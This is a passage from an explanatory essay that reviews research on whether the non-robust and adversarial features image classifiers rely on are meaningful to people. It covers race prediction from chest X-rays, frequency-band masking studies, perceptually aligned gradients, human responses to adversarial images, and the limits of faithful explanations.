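A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), did test radiologists, though on unfiltered images. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, judged patients' sex, age and race from X-rays alone, using 480 images from MIMIC balanced by those attributes. They identified sex fairly well, age much less well and race only marginally better than guessing. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of CheXzero, a model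 that had learned from X-rays and their written reports. The classifier's AUC was 0.78 for identifying Black patients and 0.92 for identifying women.

This is good evidence that experienced radiologists don't recognise race in a chest X-ray without being taught how, but it doesn't show that they are unable to see the relevant feature. By design, the radiologists had no practice, whereas the classifier learned from labelled examples. They have little reason to learn the connection in their normal work, because patients' records already contain such details. They also had to pick a single label for each image, and graded ratings might have given them a somewhat higher AUC. Teaching radiologists with a few hundred labelled X-rays and retesting them on new ones, first unfiltered and then filtered, would show whether they can't see the feature or just haven't learned what it indicates.

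Nobody has identified the feature that lets networks predict a patient's race from an X-ray. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. Masking any one of nine squares of the X-ray had little effect on the networks' performance. In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues report that networks trained on a single square distinguished white patients from others with AUCs from 0.60 to 0.88, so the information is spread over most of the image.

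A network trained on MIMIC data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of 0.75, far below 0.98, and this result deserves more attention than it gets in the paper's main text. Balancing the data may have left too few images to train on, or disease may explain more than the other tests suggest. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* raises a similar concern. It reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well across institutions. It attributes the race predictions to known confounders, other characteristics that differ on average between the groups. The X-ray networks did generalise, so the same explanation may not apply to them.

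### Which frequencies do people use?

The X-ray networks could use fine detail that meant nothing to the co-authors. Subramanian and colleagues measured which frequencies people and networks use to recognize ordinary photographs. The method, called critical band masking, adds noise to one band of frequencies at a time and leaves the photograph's own frequencies in place. If noise in a band ruins recognition, the observer was using that band.

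Fourteen people classified 1,050 greyscale photographs into sixteen categories, after the 50 practice trials and with unlimited time. The noise came in four strengths and seven bands, each one octave wide, which means that its highest frequency was double its lowest. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven thresholds and measured its width at half its height:

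bandwidth in octaves = 2σ√(ln 4),

where σ is the standard deviation of the curve.

People's bandwidth was 1.00 octave, about the same as in earlier experiments with letters and striped patterns. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The researchers summarise this as two to four times the human bandwidth, although the top figure is nearly six times. The individual estimates are probably rough because the experiment used only four strengths of noise, but all 76 networks had bandwidths at least twice the human average.

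Networks respond to noise at frequencies where it doesn't bother people, so a feature in those frequencies is a good candidate for one that networks use and people don't. But people might still be able to use it if they had nothing else, just as they can recognise a line drawing without colour or shading. Subramanian and colleagues note that masking a band with noise and filtering it out give different results in people, so measuring the width of the band in which noise bothers people can't replace testing whether they recognise the filtered images.

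### Why robust features tend to look meaningful

Adversarial training widened the networks' frequency band, making it less like people's. This is surprising because the features of adversarially trained networks usually look more meaningful than those of ordinary ones. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that the representations of adversarially trained networks are approximately invertible, meaning that an image reconstructed from the network's internal numbers resembles the original. People can also inspect an individual feature by changing an image until the feature responds strongly.

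The same effect appears in a network's input gradient, which gives the direction in pixel space that most increases the score of a class:

g = ∇ₓ f_c(x),

where f_c(x) is the score of class c for image x. Moving an image a long way in this direction usually adds what looks like noise if the network is ordinary. If the network is robust, it tends to add recognisable parts of the class, such as a beak. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

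This is partly because of how robust features are defined. In the linear case described earlier, a feature with usefulness ρ is robust only if ρσ > ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the images along the feature's direction and ε is the largest change an attacker is allowed to make. Usefulness can't be more than 1, so σ must be greater than ε. Changing a robust feature by one standard deviation therefore takes a larger change to the image than the attacker can make. Since ε is usually chosen so that attacks are hard to see, robust features tend to involve changes that people notice.

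This is only a tendency, because how visible a change is also depends on how it is spread over the image. A change of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each of its 3,072 numbers by about 5 steps out of 255, which is hard to see. A change of the same length concentrated on 100 of those numbers shifts each of the 100 by about 25 steps.

Evidence is mixed on how robust a network must be for its gradients to align with human perception. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports aligned gradients even in networks that were trained against very small perturbations and were not very robust. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports them in moderately robust networks but not in weakly or excessively robust ones. The papers may define weak robustness differently, and the later one measured alignment without human participants,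 by comparing each gradient with an estimate of ∇ₓ log p(x), the direction that makes an image more typical of the dataset.

*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) describes the prevailing explanation, that robust networks learn features closer to those of human vision, but also points out that countless changes can make an image look more like a given class. A network whose gradient adds a beak could therefore be recognising birds in many ways, most of which may be unlike a person's.

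A convincing picture is weaker evidence than a recognition test, partly because the viewer normally knows which class the network was supposed to add, and a beak is much easier to find after reading the word "bird". Researchers also choose which pictures to print, and the procedure exaggerates the feature far beyond its strength in a photograph. Even when a picture shows that a network uses something visible, the network may use other features too. For example, images in Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset look like their labels, but Crawford and colleagues found signs that networks trained on them also learn non-robust features.

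Carter and colleagues give a more direct reason for caution. When they applied their pixel selection to an adversarially robust network, it also made confident predictions from scattered pixels that looked meaningless. To test properly whether robust features are meaningful to people, a researcher could show participants unlabeled images from the robust dataset and ask them to choose among the ten classes, using the non-robust dataset as a control.

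### Do people respond to adversarial images?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested the assumption that people can't make sense of images designed to fool networks. In most of their experiments, people guessed which label a network had given to an image. In the first, 200 people saw patterns that a network had confidently classified as familiar objects, and chose between the network's label and a random one. They chose the network's label 74% of the time.

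Zhou and Firestone often reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. This was about 90% even when people had 48 labels to choose from. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that a person could count as agreeing after matching the network on only 2 of 48 images. They recalculated the average agreement, shown below. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance:

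| Images | Choices | Average agreement | Chance | Share above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, against a random label | 2 | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Patterns, against the network's second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Patterns, against all the labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |

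How often people agree with the network depends heavily on the other labels they can choose from. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each, all sharing an obvious property with the image. An orange curve, for example, could be a volcano, a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. Agreement was 28.5%, where chance is 25%, compared with 49.8% when the wrong labels were random. So people were mostly using colours and simple shapes to rule out bad options. The network was more than 99% confident with a thousand labels available.

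These experiments show that "unrecognisable" is too strong for some of the images, and a few of the patterns look like their labels. Practice may also help, as the preprint *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports that people agreed with the network more often on the last trial than on the first. But most of the images were synthetic patterns or had obvious alterations, so the results are little evidence of whether people can interpret the faint, non-robust features in a slightly perturbed photograph.

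Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether adversarial perturbations influence what people see. In their cleanest experiment, 389 people compared two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, with unlimited time. The researchers had perturbed one copy towards one class, such as cat, and the other towards a second class, such as truck. They asked in some trials which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy can't explain the results, since the right answer changed with the question.

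When no pixel value changed by more than 2 of 255 steps, people chose the copy that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials. A network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. The human effect was small but statistically reliable and grew with the size of the perturbation. In a separate experiment, people preferred perturbations made with self-attention networks, the family that includes vision transformers, to those made with convolutional ones. Their choices were weakly correlated with the strength of the edges in the perturbation, so some of the influence may come from faint contours.

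This result rules out the claim that people don't respond to non-robust features at all, but it is far from showing that the features are meaningful to them. Someone who picks the "cat" copy 52 times in 100 can't use the perturbation to recognise a cat, and probably couldn't identify what influenced their choice.

### Can an explanation be both faithful and meaningful?

In their 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations can't be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. A faithful explanation has to mention the features that a prediction depends on. If some of these mean nothing to people, the explanation must either leave them out or include something that people can't understand. Making models understandable would then require changing their training, since no method of explaining them afterwards could solve the problem.

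Carter and colleagues reach a similar view from their pixel experiments. If a model relies on patterns that look like nonsense, a faithful explanation should look like nonsense too. A method designed to produce sensible-looking explanations would mislead people about such a model.

The argument is sound for a model that relies on features nobody can understand, but people may understand a non-robust feature. Whether a feature is meaningful depends on what people can see and learn, not on how large a change is needed to reverse it, which determines its robustness. A small perturbation could erase the hairline fracture in the earlier example, but a radiologist still understands what the fracture is. A particular camera's colour cast may survive any small perturbation and yet mean nothing to the person looking at the picture. Researchers therefore have to test on people whether a given non-robust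 feature is meaningful.

"Meaningful" can also mean either that people recognise a feature when they see it or that they understand a description of it. An explanation that highlights pixels works only if people recognise what is in them, but an explanation in words or measurements can describe a feature that nobody perceives directly. For example, if a classifier uses the length of the opening silence in a recording, saying so is faithful and understandable even to someone who never noticed the silence. Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion applies much better to highlighted pixels than to explanations in words or measurements.

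The second kind requires somebody to find out what the feature is, and it may not correspond to anything outside the network. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether the inscrutable features that networks detect are real patterns that science could investigate or artefacts of how networks process data. He compares artefacts to lens flare, which comes from the interaction of light with a camera and isn't an object in the scene. An artefact can still be informative, since someone who understands lens flare can use it to work out where the sun was. So it would be a mistake to discard all such features or to trust them without knowing where they come from.

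Buckner's question is more useful than asking whether non-robust features in general are meaningful, because the answer differs between features. Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations look like artefacts of the network they fooled, while at least some of Ilyas and colleagues' perturbations contain patterns in the data. The X-ray feature predicted race in several hospitals and with several network designs, so it is very unlikely to be a quirk of one network. It could still be an artefact of how hospitals take and process X-rays, and Gichoya and colleagues suggest isolating different signals before the image is reconstructed.

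Until somebody identifies that feature, a radiologist can't tell from a highlighted X-ray whether a diagnostic model is using it. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend checking such models' performance separately by racial identity, sex and age, which doesn't require anyone to see the feature.
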